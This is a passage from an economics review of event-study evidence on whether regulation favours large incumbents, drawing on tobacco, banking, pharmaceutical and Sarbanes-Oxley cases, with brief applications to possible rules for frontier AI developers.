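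This incumbent advantage was unusual because the company that gained 70% was the smallest of the five, and it gained because it could spoil the arrangement for the others. A researcher who checked only whether large companies' shares outperformed those of small companies would have concluded that the settlement hurt large companies.

The McCain bill weakened the large companies' protection from both lawsuits and rivals, so the share-price reaction to it can't show how much investors valued each. The bill kept a charge on each pack but offered much less protection from lawsuits. The committee's version also cut the charge by 75% on a small company's first 150 million packs. Bulow and Klemperer calculated that this would have let a newcomer undercut Philip Morris by 80 cents a pack. The large companies lost $8.1 billion in market value when the committee approved the bill, a figure that combines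 both effects.

The barrier to rivals was also weaker than Bulow and Klemperer expected. Sloan and colleagues found that the four original signatories lost market share after 1998 to small companies that signed later and to others that never signed. The abstract of *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* reports no evident change in the industry's concentration. So the price rise seems to have been large enough for small makers to expand despite the escrow rule.

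Sloan and colleagues also found that $100 invested in tobacco companies at the start of 1999 was worth $162 at the end of 2002, compared with $73 for the S&P 500. RJR did best, at $277, and Philip Morris reached $153, slightly less than Liggett. But over four years, the collapse of technology shares and the progress of the remaining lawsuits affected these returns at least as much as the settlement did, and Sloan and colleagues accept that the companies might have done even better without the litigation.

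### Philip Morris and the 2009 law

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which President Obama signed on 22 June 2009, gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over how companies make and sell tobacco products. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2000 that the agency lacked this authority. Philip Morris supported the bill. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, the next two largest companies, argued that it would preserve Philip Morris's market share, as The Washington Times (2009) reported.

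Their argument is plausible. A company with half the market and the best-known brand loses little when advertising becomes harder, while a competitor loses its chance to win those smokers over. A demanding review of new products has the same effect. The Independent Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, noted that Philip Morris's owner, Altria, had lobbied long and hard for the bill.

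In Partnership to End Addiction's *Big Tobacco Could See Big Benefits in FDA Regulations*, Altria's spokesperson gave another reason, saying that the law would make business more predictable and could let new companies compete with less harmful products. Matt Myers, the president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, said in the same article that costs would rise only for irresponsible companies, whatever their size. Public health groups had wanted the law for years, so their interests may have coincided with Altria's, in which case Altria's lobbying would not count as capture.

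Share prices should help answer this question, because three companies that sold little besides tobacco took opposite sides on the bill. If it favored Philip Morris, as Reynolds and Lorillard argued, shares in its parent company, Altria, should have outperformed theirs whenever the bill's chances improved. But Dahiya and Yermack's data end in 1999 and Sloan and colleagues' in 2002, so neither study can test this. The case that Philip Morris gained an advantage in 2009 rests mainly on what the companies said and did.

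Even a good study of the final vote in June 2009 might find little, because investors probably already expected the bill to pass. The Bush administration had opposed earlier versions, so much of the increase in the bill's chances probably came with the presidential election of November 2008. Market swings that month, when Geithner was selected as Treasury secretary, were large enough to produce false effects.

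### The nicotine announcement of 2017

On Friday 28 July 2017 the FDA said it would consider limiting the nicotine in cigarettes to non-addictive levels. This was much closer to a surprise. Clissold (2017), in *FDA Announces a Major Shake Up in Tobacco Regulatory Policy*, called it a stunning development.

Altria's shares fell by as much as 19% that morning, their biggest intraday fall since 1999, and British American Tobacco, which had just bought the rest of Reynolds, fell by as much as 11% (BNN Bloomberg, 2017). Later in the day, Altria was down 10% and British American Tobacco 8.5% (Fox Business, *FDA Seeks to Reduce Nicotine in Cigarettes to Nonaddictive Levels*). These are raw returns, but adjusting for an ordinary day's market movement would change little for falls this large. The choice of window matters more, because Altria's loss at the morning low was almost twice its loss later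 in the day.

Investors weren't certain the rule would take effect. If the announcement raised the rule's chance of taking effect from zero to 20%, a 10% fall in Altria's share price implies that the rule itself would halve the company's value. If it raised the chance to 50%, the implied loss is 20%.

The companies' public response was calm. Truth Initiative's *3 reactions to FDA's new plan for tobacco regulation* contrasts the fall in the industry's shares with a statement that the industry was well prepared and looked forward to taking part. The plan would have seemed harmless from the statements alone, which is also a reason for caution about Altria's enthusiasm in 2009. Altria had spent years helping to give the FDA this authority, but its shares lost about a tenth of their value in a day when the FDA first moved towards using it on nicotine.

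Some observers were more optimistic about the large companies. The stockbroker Berenberg, which AJ Bell (2017) quotes, noted that the law bars the FDA from forcing nicotine down to zero. Optimists also argued that the plan would push smokers towards substitutes such as e-cigarettes, where the large tobacco companies were already strong. On that view, cigarette makers would recover some of their cigarette losses by taking business from smaller vaping firms.

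*Cigarette Maker Stocks Plunge on FDA Announcement, But Health Experts Are Skeptical* (Court 2017) reported that the same announcement postponed the FDA's reviews of cigars and e-cigarettes, which makes the stock reactions harder to interpret. The delay probably helped small e-cigarette makers most, since they would have found the reviews hardest to afford. British American Tobacco, the largest vapour company in the world, did lose less than Altria. But it also sold far more of its cigarettes outside the United States, where the FDA has no authority, and that would explain the gap even if the delay had no effect.

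## Did banking rules raise the value of the largest banks?

Any gains to cigarette makers came from higher prices and fewer lawsuits. A large bank can instead gain from its lenders' belief that the government would rescue it. Regulators have sometimes strengthened that belief while writing rules intended to make banks safer.

### The eleven banks of 1984

Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, nearly collapsed in 1984. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally insures deposits up to a fixed limit, but it covered all of the bank's deposits. According to the FDIC's history of the episode, the phrase "too big to fail" came from the debate that followed over whether regulators had to treat large banks differently from small ones. In September, Todd Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency (the supervisor of nationally chartered banks), defended the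 rescue before Congress. According to R Street, a think tank, the *Wall Street Journal* reported him as saying that the government would not currently let any of the 11 largest banks fail.

*Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (O'Hara and Shaw, 1990) found that shares in the too-big-to-fail banks rose on this news and shares in other banks fell. The effects varied with a bank's size and solvency. *An Event Study Analysis of Too-Big-to-Fail After the Dodd-Frank Act* (Allen, Cyree and colleagues, 2018) points out that the gains went to all the banks the *Journal* had identified, including some that Conover's office did not supervise. Investors were evidently relying on the newspaper's account of the policy.

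A guarantee like this directly protects a bank's creditors, not its shareholders, and Continental's shareholders lost everything. Shareholders in the other big banks gained because creditors who expect a rescue accept lower interest rates. Suppose a bank with a market value of $50 billion has borrowed $100 billion that deposit insurance does not cover. If the expected rescue lowers its interest rate on that debt by 0.6 percentage points, the bank saves $600 million a year. Discounted at 10%, and ignoring tax, that is worth $6 billion, or 12% of its market value.

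Banks outside the group have to compete for the same customers while paying more for funding, and a government rescue looks less likely for them. If a protection goes only to incumbents, one would expect large firms' shares to rise and small rivals' shares to fall, and here a few sentences of testimony produced that pattern. But this is only one date, and Cohn and colleagues' placebo tests showed that a one-day gap in returns between large and small companies is weak evidence.

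### Shares and debt after the 2008 crisis

Governments rescued many banks in 2008 and then wrote rules to make another rescue less likely. In *Financial Sector Reform After the Crisis*, Schäfer, Schnabel and Weder di Mauro (2013) studied four national reforms using share prices and the price of insurance against a bank's default. This insurance is called a *credit default swap* (CDS), and its yearly price, the *spread*, is quoted in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At 100 basis points, insuring $10 million of a bank's debt costs $100,000 a year.

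The spread helps to explain why a bank's shares fell. If a rule makes a rescue less likely, lenders face more risk and the spread rises. If a rule stops the bank from taking large risks, its shares may also fall, but the spread falls too. However, a rule that only reduces profits also raises the spread, because the bank has less to absorb losses with.

Schäfer and colleagues dated the news by going through newspaper front pages and counting each lead story about a reform as an event, assuming that editors lead with what readers don't already know. This is better than using official dates, though a sharp fall in bank shares can itself put a story on the front page. The table shows the total abnormal returns and spread changes over the main events, measured against the previous 140 trading days.

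| Country | Main measure | Bank shares | CDS spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Dodd-Frank Act, including the Volcker rule against banks trading for their own profit | −2.8% | +36 points |
| United Kingdom | Separating deposit-taking from investment banking | −3.2% | +18 points |
| Switzerland | Much higher capital requirements for the largest banks | −2.6% | +12 points |
| Germany | A procedure for winding up failing banks, and a small bank tax | −0.3% | +2 points |

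American news accounts for much of the fall in bank shares outside the United States. When President Obama announced the Volcker rule on 21 January 2010, British bank shares fell by about 5% and Swiss ones by 1.5%. Excluding the American announcements, British bank shares rose by about 3% over the events of Britain's own reform, mainly because the government postponed it until after the 2015 election. That news raised the shares by 8.5% in two days and cut spreads by 16 points. American bank shares also rose, by 2.8%, when the parties in Congress agreed to weaken the Volcker rule in June 2010.

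These reversals are fairly good evidence that investors expected the reforms to cost banks money. The totals are less reliable, because the American ones include only the eight of fifteen events on which shares or spreads moved significantly.

It is less clear whether the largest banks lost most. In the American sample, the systemically important banks did worse than the others by 7.6 percentage points in total, but the others were Capital One, U.S. Bancorp and the insurer MetLife, all large themselves. In Britain the comparison group was a single bank, Standard Chartered, which regulators added to their own list of systemically important banks in 2012.

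Schäfer and colleagues read the rising spreads as a sign that lenders had become less confident of a rescue. The published version, *Financial Sector Reform after the Subprime Crisis* (2016), adds that the comparison is with the period after the bailouts, when confidence in a rescue was presumably high. The reforms also fell short by the researchers' own benchmark, an estimate that government support lowered borrowing costs by 60 to 80 basis points in 2009. Even the total rise in American spreads was well below that.

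Gao, Liao and Wang (2018), in *Capital markets' assessment of the economic impact of the Dodd–Frank Act*, compared the shares and bonds of large financial firms with those of small and medium-sized ones as the same American law took shape. Large firms' shares fell, which agrees with Schäfer and colleagues, but their bonds rose. Bondholders seem to have expected the firms to take fewer risks, whereas the rising CDS spreads suggest that lenders felt less safe.

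The two results are hard to reconcile, and I would put more weight on the bonds.

Gao and colleagues subtracted the change at smaller firms over the same period. Schäfer and colleagues compared each bank's spread only with its own earlier average, so a general rise in fear about banks would count as an effect of the reform. More than a quarter of the American increase in spreads came on 20 May 2010, when the Senate passed its bill during the Greek debt crisis.

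Allen and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues also found a split among the large firms. Firms with more than $50 billion in assets lost value on average as the bill advanced, but the six biggest banks gained. Investors may have expected the law to burden every large firm but not to end rescues of the very largest.

Allen and colleagues tested this using the clause of the law that ended the Federal Reserve's power to make emergency loans to a single failing firm. If investors had believed it, the gains of 1984 should have reversed. The largest banks' shares barely reacted. When the clause limited emergency lending to broad programmes, the shares of 11 of the 55 banks in the sample fell significantly, and eight of those banks were in the smallest group. They conclude that investors still expected a rescue for the banks that regulators watched most closely. However, the rule wasn't final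 until November 2015, and an effect that entered prices gradually over five years would also look like no reaction.

### The cost of the rule and the value of the label

After the crisis, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies asked regulators to write special rules for *global systemically important banks*, those whose failure would disrupt the wider financial system and economy. These banks would need more capital (money from shareholders, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything), closer supervision, and plans for winding them up if they failed. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, published the first official list of these banks on 4 November 2011.

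Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015), in *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking*, measured how the share prices of the 300 largest banks from 52 countries reacted to 12 events between 2008 and 2011. Some events brought news about the rules, and others about which banks the rules would cover. The rules lowered the value of the banks they applied to. Being officially named as one of those banks raised a bank's value, but only enough to offset part of the loss.

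The opposite signs make sense if we treat each piece of news as changing two probabilities. Let *B* be what a certain rescue is worth to shareholders and *C* what the rules cost them, both as a percentage of the share price. If news changes the chance of a rescue by Δ*q* and the chance that the rules will apply by Δ*k*, the shares move by

Δ*q* × *B* − Δ*k* × *C*

Suppose *B* is 12%, as in the borrowing example, and *C* is 6%. When leaders agree on strict rules, investors raise their estimate of the chance that the rules will apply to a big bank from 20% to 80%, and its shares fall 3.6%. Later the bank's name appears on the list. The rules are now certain to apply to it, which lowers its shares another 1.2%, but investors also raise their estimate of the chance of a rescue from 70% to 90%, which adds 2.4%. The shares rise 1.2% that day and end up 2.4% below where they began.

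A bank that narrowly misses the list escapes the rules but looks less likely to get a rescue. If the chance of the rules drops from 40% to zero and the chance of a rescue drops from 50% to 30%, the two effects can cancel and leave the share price unchanged.

Moenninghoff and colleagues checked in three ways whether the label's benefit came from an expected rescue, and two of the results supported that explanation. Shares of banks with more government ownership reacted less to the label, which fits because a bank the state already owns has less to gain from an implied promise of state support. Banks facing a larger capital surcharge also gained less, according to *Is the New Regulation for Global Systemically Important Banks Effective in Limiting “Too Big to Fail”?* (2015), a summary from the Swiss Finance Institute. In the third check, the home country's credit rating had no clear relationship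 with the gains, although a rescue promise from a financially strong country should be worth more. The summary suggests this was because investors expected European rescue funds to step in where a single government could not.

The measured gain from the label probably understates the value of the guarantee, because the same announcement also made the rules more certain. The loss from the rules also combines two effects, the expense of extra capital and supervision and the weakening of the guarantee as regulators find ways to close a large bank without a bailout. Share prices reflect only the total, so they can't show how much of the loss comes from weakening the guarantee, which is the purpose of the reform.

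### When investors can guess the list

According to Allen and colleagues' review, three other studies found no reaction to the official list of November 2011. In November 2009 and November 2010, the *Financial Times* had published what it said were the regulators' lists. In July 2011 the regulators published their selection method, which let anyone with the banks' accounts work out most of the names. One of the three studies, by Bongini, Nieri and Pelagatti, found gains when the method was published, but only in Europe, and banks left off the list gained too.

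The timing of the announcements also makes their effects hard to isolate. Schäfer and colleagues ended their data in October 2011, days before the official list appeared, because the euro crisis had begun to dominate bank prices. According to *Do CDS markets care about the G-SIB status?* (Bellia, Heynderickx and colleagues, 2020), many of the rule announcements in Moenninghoff and colleagues' study came at G20 summits, where leaders were also dealing with the crisis.

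Bellia and colleagues followed 46 European banks through both leaks and every official list up to 2017. At the early events, the CDS spreads of the listed banks reacted less than those of other banks, which suggests that lenders treated them differently. The later lists produced no clear pattern. Few banks joined or left from year to year, so these lists contained little news, and Bellia and colleagues looked more closely at banks near the cut-off, whose listing was somewhat uncertain.

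Kleinow, Nell and colleagues (2014), in *The value of being systemically important*, likewise found that the label did not always raise share prices. The initial reaction can also reverse within days. The European Banking Authority published a list of nationally important banks in April 2016, and according to *On Becoming an O-SII*, their shares fell at first but investors changed their minds within a few days. Similarly, Lutz (2015), in *Systematically Important Banks and Increased Capital Requirements in the Dodd-Frank Era*, found that shares fell after the Federal Reserve proposed higher capital requirements in September 2014, but that the fall disappeared after three days. In both cases, measuring only the first day would show a fall that might not appear over a full week.

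The largest estimate is for insurers. Dewenter and Riddick, summarised by CLS Blue Sky Blog (2015), found that insurers on the global list gained an average of 11.7%, or $17.2 billion in all, over eight announcements. Riskier insurers gained more, as expected if the gain came from a guarantee. But the first announcement was the 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG, so the figure mixes the value of being on the list with investors' relief that the government was stopping a panic.

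A law that names a class of frontier developers could have the same two effects. Audits and reporting would cost the named companies money, while the label might reassure customers or suggest that the government considers the company too important to lose. Nobody has promised to rescue an AI developer's creditors, so any benefit would not come from a bank-style guarantee. If the law sets a size threshold, investors can work out the names from the bill, much as they did with banks in July 2011. The day the list appears would then be the wrong day to study, and companies close to the threshold would be the most informative.

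### Growing past a threshold

Banks have acted as though growing past a certain size were worth paying for. Allen and colleagues cite Brewer and Jagtiani, who estimated that banks paid at least $14 billion in extra premiums for mergers that made them big enough to be considered too big to fail. No official size threshold existed at the time, so Brewer and Jagtiani had to guess at one, such as $100 billion of assets.

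The Dodd-Frank Act required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to run their own stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe recession, and put banks with $50 billion or more under stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve. Leledakis and Pyrgiotakis (2019), in *U.S. Bank M&As in the Post-Dodd-Frank Act Era*, found that mergers creating a bank of less than $10 billion produced more value for shareholders after the law than before it. They link the gain to savings on compliance, and found no such change in mergers outside the United States. This suggests that banks below the $10 billion threshold still had compliance costs they could reduce by merging.

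*Does regulation only bite the less profitable?* (Goel, Lewrick and Mathur, 2021, updated 2024) examines the stepped capital surcharges on global banks. Among banks close to a threshold between steps, the less profitable ones shrank while the more profitable ones kept expanding. This evidence concerns balance sheets, not share prices, but it suggests that a threshold can favour stronger incumbents over weaker ones of similar size.

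In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply them to banks above $100 billion. This change allows a reversal test like Eckbo's. If the original law had helped the largest banks by burdening mid-sized competitors, the change should have lowered the largest banks' share prices and raised those of the mid-sized banks. Choosing a date for the test is difficult because investors had expected looser bank rules since the November 2016 presidential election.

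When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the American authorities protected all its depositors, including those above the insurance limit, although the bank was not on the global list. It had about $210 billion in assets. Its shareholders, like Continental's, lost their money.

### Gains at the taxpayer's expense

Smokers fund a cigarette maker's gain from higher prices, but much of a bank's gain from a guarantee comes from whoever would fund the rescue. *FSLIC Forbearances to Stockholders and the Value of Savings and Loan Shares* (Thomson, 1987) described the similar practice of letting insolvent savings institutions stay open as a transfer to shareholders from the deposit insurer, and ultimately from taxpayers. An event study measures the shareholders' gain but not the taxpayers' loss, because taxpayers have no share price.

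Similarly, a fall in a bank's market value isn't necessarily a loss to society. Suppose a reform takes $6 billion off a bank's market value by removing a guarantee that was costing taxpayers $6 billion. Taxpayers save what the shareholders lose, so society as a whole loses nothing, and the bank's smaller competitors no longer face a subsidised rival.

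## Did drug regulation favour large pharmaceutical companies?

A law that makes new products hard to launch protects the products already on sale. American drug regulation has done this since 1962, which makes it the closest precedent for requiring developers to win approval before releasing a powerful AI model. The evidence that it helped large drug companies comes from sales and counts of new drugs. Economists have often studied drug makers' share prices, but mostly to measure the effects of recalls, price controls and subsidies.

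### The 1962 amendments

Before 1962, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mainly in Europe, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which also required proof that a drug worked. Companies therefore had to run longer and more expensive trials. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put the cost of developing a drug at $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times the early-1960s cost. Development time rose from a couple of years to most of a decade.

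Companies introduced about 42 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Sam Peltzman concluded in a 1973 study that the amendments had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the proportion of drugs that didn't work. The Cato figures imply a much larger increase in cost, partly because they include inflation.

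Peltzman also estimated that weaker competition between drugs cost consumers an extra $50 million a year, and that illness and death that could have been prevented by drugs that were never launched cost a net $300 million to $400 million. Drug companies received only the $50 million, and they lost the profits they would have made on the unlaunched drugs.

The timing supports Peltzman, because the number of new drugs had been rising slightly before 1962 and then dropped at once. But thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) controls for this using trends in the United Kingdom, where thalidomide had been on sale. Britain introduced its own safety reviews in the 1960s, so the comparison measures only the extra burden of the American rules.

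Thomas found that this burden caused devastating losses of research productivity at small American companies and moderate losses at the largest. The largest companies also gained sales because they had fewer competitors, and Thomas concluded that these gains more than made up for their lost productivity.

One likely reason is that a large company can spread the risk of failure. Suppose that trials cost $24 million per drug and that one drug in five succeeds. A company that can afford to test only one drug has an 80% chance of ending up with nothing, compared with 11% for a company that can afford to test ten. Large companies may also get faster decisions, even without capturing the regulator, because its staff already know their work.

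Thomas's result is the strongest evidence in the drug literature that incumbents gained in absolute terms, but it concerns sales, and shareholders care about profits. A company that sells $100 million more because rivals have disappeared, but spends $120 million more on trials, is worse off. Peltzman's counts of new drugs are even less informative about profits, since a fall in new drugs could leave large companies richer or poorer.

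Both studies also needed many years of data, because a drug approval rule changes the industry slowly. A small company in 1962 could keep selling its existing drugs. It lost market share later, as their patents expired and it had no new drugs to replace them. Developing a drug took most of a decade and patents lasted 17 years, so the full change in market structure took decades. Comparing market shares two or three years after such a rule would probably show little effect. AI companies replace their models within months, so an approval rule for AI might show its effects sooner.

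Lowering a barrier to entry can have a faster effect. *Peltzman Revisited* found that after the government made generic drugs easier to approve in 2017, significantly more companies entered the American drug market and prices fell. Generics are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. Their makers don't have to repeat the original trials, so they can respond to a rule change within a few years.

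### What investors expected in 1962

If investors had foreseen that the amendments would reduce competition, large drug makers' shares should have risen as the law approached. *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements* (Dranove and Olsen, 1994) examines share prices just before the law passed, when companies around the world were withdrawing dangerous drugs. Announcements about these drugs tended to lower the shares of the drug's maker and of the industry as a whole.

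Share prices might have fallen across the industry because patients lost confidence in all drugs, or because investors expected the scandals to bring stricter testing. Dranove and Olsen found no effect of the scandals on sales of other drugs. Shares in European drug makers that did little business in the United States did not react either, although a general loss of confidence in medicines should have hurt them too. In the 1970s and 1980s, when no comparable law was pending, recalls lowered only the share price of the company concerned. Together, these findings suggest that investors were pricing in the cost of tougher American testing.

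The one share-price study close to the 1962 law found the pattern expected if the law only imposed costs, whereas Thomas found an apparent gain for the largest companies. Both can be right, because a few very large companies could have lost little or gained even if the industry lost on average. Investors in 1962 may also have found it easier to estimate the cost of trials than to foresee how many competitors would drop out over the next twenty years. If so, an event study done at the time would have missed most of the incumbent advantage, however well the researcher chose the dates.

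### How one company's failure affects its rivals

In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman studied drug and car recalls, including 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981. They found that the recalling companies' shareholders lost more than the direct cost of the recalls, and that competitors' shares also fell.

A competitor's share price combines several effects. Suppose a drug maker withdraws a product, and the prospect of winning some of its customers adds 1% to a rival's value. Some patients become wary of all such drugs, which lowers the rival's value by 0.5%. The scandal also raises the chance of a strict law by 20 percentage points, and the law would reduce the rival's value by 10%, so its shares lose another 2%. Overall, the rival's shares fall 1.5%, whereas they would have risen 0.5% without the threat of a law.

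This may be why studies of recalls disagree. Dranove and Olsen found that losses in the 1970s and 1980s stayed with the recalling company, which conflicts with Jarrell and Peltzman's finding for an overlapping period. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* examined 1,460 recalls announced by American agencies between 1990 and 2014 and found that rivals' shares rose in the short term. In the drug market, Cawley and Rizzo's *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals* likewise found that rivals gained after the weight-loss drugs Pondimin and Redux, both ingredients of "fen-phen", were withdrawn in September 1997. Some patients gave up treatment altogether, but the remaining drugs of the same type benefited overall.

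Rivals therefore often gain from a competitor's failure, but the losses of the early 1960s show that they can suffer when the failure makes regulation more likely. For the same reason, an accident at one AI developer could lower every developer's share price. That risk would give large developers a reason to support safety rules even if the rules didn't raise rivals' costs. If a careless competitor's accident could reduce an incumbent's value by 1.5%, a rule that prevents such accidents would benefit the incumbent, and investors who saw this would bid up its shares. They would do the same if the rule made customers more trusting.

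Large companies also seem to withstand the failure of their own drugs better. *Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors* (2002) found that the higher a company's market value, the smaller its shareholders' losses when it withdrew a drug. Losses were larger for drugs still in advanced trials than for drugs already on sale. Higgins, Yan and Chatterjee (2021), in *Unpacking the Effects of Adverse Regulatory Events*, estimated an average loss of between $569 million and $882 million when a drug's official label was changed, usually to add a warning. They attributed only $186 million of that to lower sales of the drug itself and the rest to a decline in the company's future innovation. A loss of that size is under 1% of the value of a $100 billion company but could put a small one out of business.

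### The Clinton health plan

Unlike approval rules, price controls and subsidies change what a company earns on each sale and do little to keep competitors out. Share-price reactions to them are therefore only indirect evidence about entry barriers, but they still show how investors respond to news about regulation.

Bill Clinton campaigned for president in 1992 on a promise of health care for all Americans. In September 1993 he presented a plan that would also have held down drug prices, but it failed in Congress the next year. Ellison and Mullin (2001), in *Gradual Incorporation of Information*, followed the shares of 12 companies that developed their own drugs, from Clinton's first policy paper in January 1992 to October 1993. To estimate how these shares normally moved with the market, they used a year of returns from before the reform debate and a year from after it, leaving out the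 three years in between.

Relative to that benchmark, the shares lost 52.3% of their value. A simpler comparison with holding the whole market gives a loss of 38%. Ellison and Mullin then tried a conventional event study of 16 dated events, including primaries, speeches, leaks and the official launch. Losses in one-day windows around these events totalled only 7.9%. Seven-day windows gave a total of 27.1%, about half of the 52.3% fall.

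To find out when the rest happened, they used isotonic regression. They removed the market's movements from the share prices, then fitted a line that could stay level or step down but never rise, keeping it as close as possible to the adjusted prices. Dips that later reversed barely affect this line, so its steps down show when lasting bad news arrived.

By this measure, investors had reacted to 82% of the news by 22 February 1993, seven months before Clinton presented the plan. A fifth of the fall came between March and June 1992, as he secured the Democratic nomination and began to talk about controlling costs as well as widening coverage. More than a fifth came between the election and Hillary Clinton's appointment to run the reform task force in January 1993. Election day accounted for less than half a percentage point, because investors already expected him to win.

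Something other than health reform may have pushed the shares down. Ellison and Mullin searched newspapers for the causes of any day on which drug shares moved more than 3% relative to the market. They found six such days and could confidently explain only one, 27 April 1993, when drug shares rose 3.6% after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration was considering voluntary agreements on costs. They found no rival explanation large enough to account for the decline, but a slow fall with no visible causes is hard to attribute to anything. *Pharmaceutical market impact of the early 1990's health care debate* put the short-term loss at 22% of the total market value of 15 major companies, less than half of Ellison and Mullin's estimate.

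Ellison and Mullin also followed six makers of generic drugs, which lost 46% along a similar path. Generic makers do little research, so the similarity is some evidence that investors did not see the plan mainly as a threat to research. It also suggests that the plan would not have moved profits from one group to the other. Lower prices for original drugs would have forced down the price of copies, too.

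The industry's public position changed. Roy Vagelos, the chief executive of Merck, supported Clinton for president and agreed that health care needed reform, but by February 1993 he was expressing disappointment publicly. By then Merck's shareholders had already taken most of their losses. A company's early support for regulation may rest on a wrong guess about what the rules will contain.

### Surprises, subsidies and deals

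Political surprises avoid much of the problem of news that reaches investors gradually. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown unexpectedly won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which endangered Barack Obama's health reform. In *What Does Health Reform Mean for the Healthcare Industry?*, Al-Ississ and Miller found abnormal returns of 2.8% for drug companies, 6% for managed-care insurers, and −3.5% for hospitals and other facilities. Investors evidently thought the reform would cost drug makers money, even though more people would have insurance to buy drugs with.

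A 2003 law added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, and barred the government from negotiating prices. John Friedman (2009) found that drug companies that sold more to Medicare patients gained more from the law. The study didn't compare companies by size, so it doesn't show whether large ones gained more than small ones.

The most recent evidence concerns the Trump administration's demand that American patients pay no more for drugs than patients in other rich countries. The administration sent letters to 17 large manufacturers on 31 July 2025, and Pfizer announced the first agreement on 30 September. *Taking stock of most-favored nation deals* (Kirson, Dooley and colleagues, 2026) measured the share-price reactions of the 16 that were publicly listed. As a group, they lost 3.3% on the day of the letters. They gained 3.0% on the day of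 Pfizer's deal and 8.5% over two days. Merck, which had not yet signed a deal, gained 13.9% over those two days, slightly more than Pfizer.

Shares rose even though the deals cut drug prices, because investors had feared harsher rules. The agreements mostly covered Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, where drug makers already gave deep discounts. They also offered some protection from tariffs in return for investment in American factories. Later agreements moved share prices very little, because investors already knew roughly what to expect from Pfizer's.

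All 16 companies were large, so the study can't show directly whether smaller drug makers missed out. However, when Kirson and colleagues added an index of biotechnology shares as a control, the results hardly changed. The large companies therefore seem to have gained more than the wider sector, as one would expect if the tariff protection was valuable and went only to companies that had signed or soon would. The index includes some of the same large companies, which weakens the comparison.

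The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 let the government negotiate what Medicare pays for some of its most expensive drugs. A drug becomes eligible 7 or 11 years after approval, depending on its type (*The Inflation Reduction Act and Drug Development*). Rome, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *Simulated Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022*, estimated that if the policy had applied from 2018 to 2020, it would have saved $26.5 billion on 40 top-selling drugs, or 5% of Medicare's net drug spending. Because the law targets high-selling drugs, its direct cost falls mostly on the companies that own them. Brookings (2026) found no evidence that the law had reduced research and development, and some sign of an increase.

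Neither study used share prices, and the Act would be hard to assess with an event study even though its main news came as a surprise. On 27 July 2022, Senator Joe Manchin agreed to a $740 billion package, two weeks after he had seemed to back away from a broad bill. According to EY's *Manchin, Schumer, Biden announce climate, health, tax deal* (2022), the package combined drug pricing measures with energy subsidies and new taxes, so a drug maker's share price the next morning reflected the tax changes as well as the price negotiations.

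## What do rules that cover many industries show about large and small firms?

Studies of banks, cigarette makers and drug companies rarely include enough small listed companies to compare with the large ones. A rule that covers every listed company affects enough small ones, but it leaves no unaffected companies to show how share prices would have moved without the rule.

### A law with no unaffected shares

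The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and required independent directors on audit committees. Companies also had to report on their procedures for preventing fraud and error (internal controls) and pay an auditor to check them.

The market model can't measure what a law costs when the affected companies make up the whole index. Zhang (2007), in *Economic consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, therefore estimated normal returns from foreign companies whose shares did not trade in the United States.

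The result depends heavily on the adjustment for normal returns. According to Shakespeare's 2008 review, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 Five Years On*, American shares fell by about 15% over Zhang's 17 events between January and July 2002. The fall was no longer statistically significant after Zhang subtracted the estimated normal return. Zhang then singled out four events in July, over which the adjusted fall was significant, at between 3.8% and 8.2%.

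The best-known figure, a $1.4 trillion loss in market value around the most important events, comes from the abstract of an early version of Zhang's paper, quoted by the blog Financial Rounds (2005). In a speech published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Feeney, John and Pollock (2007) used it as an upper estimate of the Act's indirect cost to the American economy. American shares were worth roughly $10 trillion in mid-2002, so $1.4 trillion is about what the unadjusted 15% fall would give. The adjusted falls would come to between $0.4 trillion and $0.8 trillion.

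Other researchers found that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act raised share prices. Jain and Rezaee, in *The Sarbanes-Oxley act of 2002 and capital-market behavior*, used twelve events and found that shares rose when the law became more likely and fell when it became less likely. Li, Pincus and Rego (2008) also found gains, which were larger for companies that had done more to manage their reported earnings.

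Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of days. Zhang's four key events include the days around 18 July, when American shares were falling steeply. Li and colleagues' events include the signing of the law at the end of July and two days in mid-August, when the market was recovering. Both studies include 24 July, when the House and Senate agreed on the final text and the S&P 500 rose by more than 5%. That rise suggests investors liked the Act only if the Act caused it, and it may have been a rebound from the previous week's losses.

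Leuz (2007) made the main criticism of Zhang's estimate in *Was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 really this costly?*, arguing that several of the key findings may have nothing to do with the Act. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reports that Leuz found other bad news on Zhang's dates, including news about Iraq. Comparing American shares with foreign ones removes the effect of such news only if it moves both equally. There was plenty of news about American accounting scandals that summer, and it probably moved American shares more. Leuz thought it plausible that a uniform rule could be very costly, but saw little evidence yet that the Act had been.

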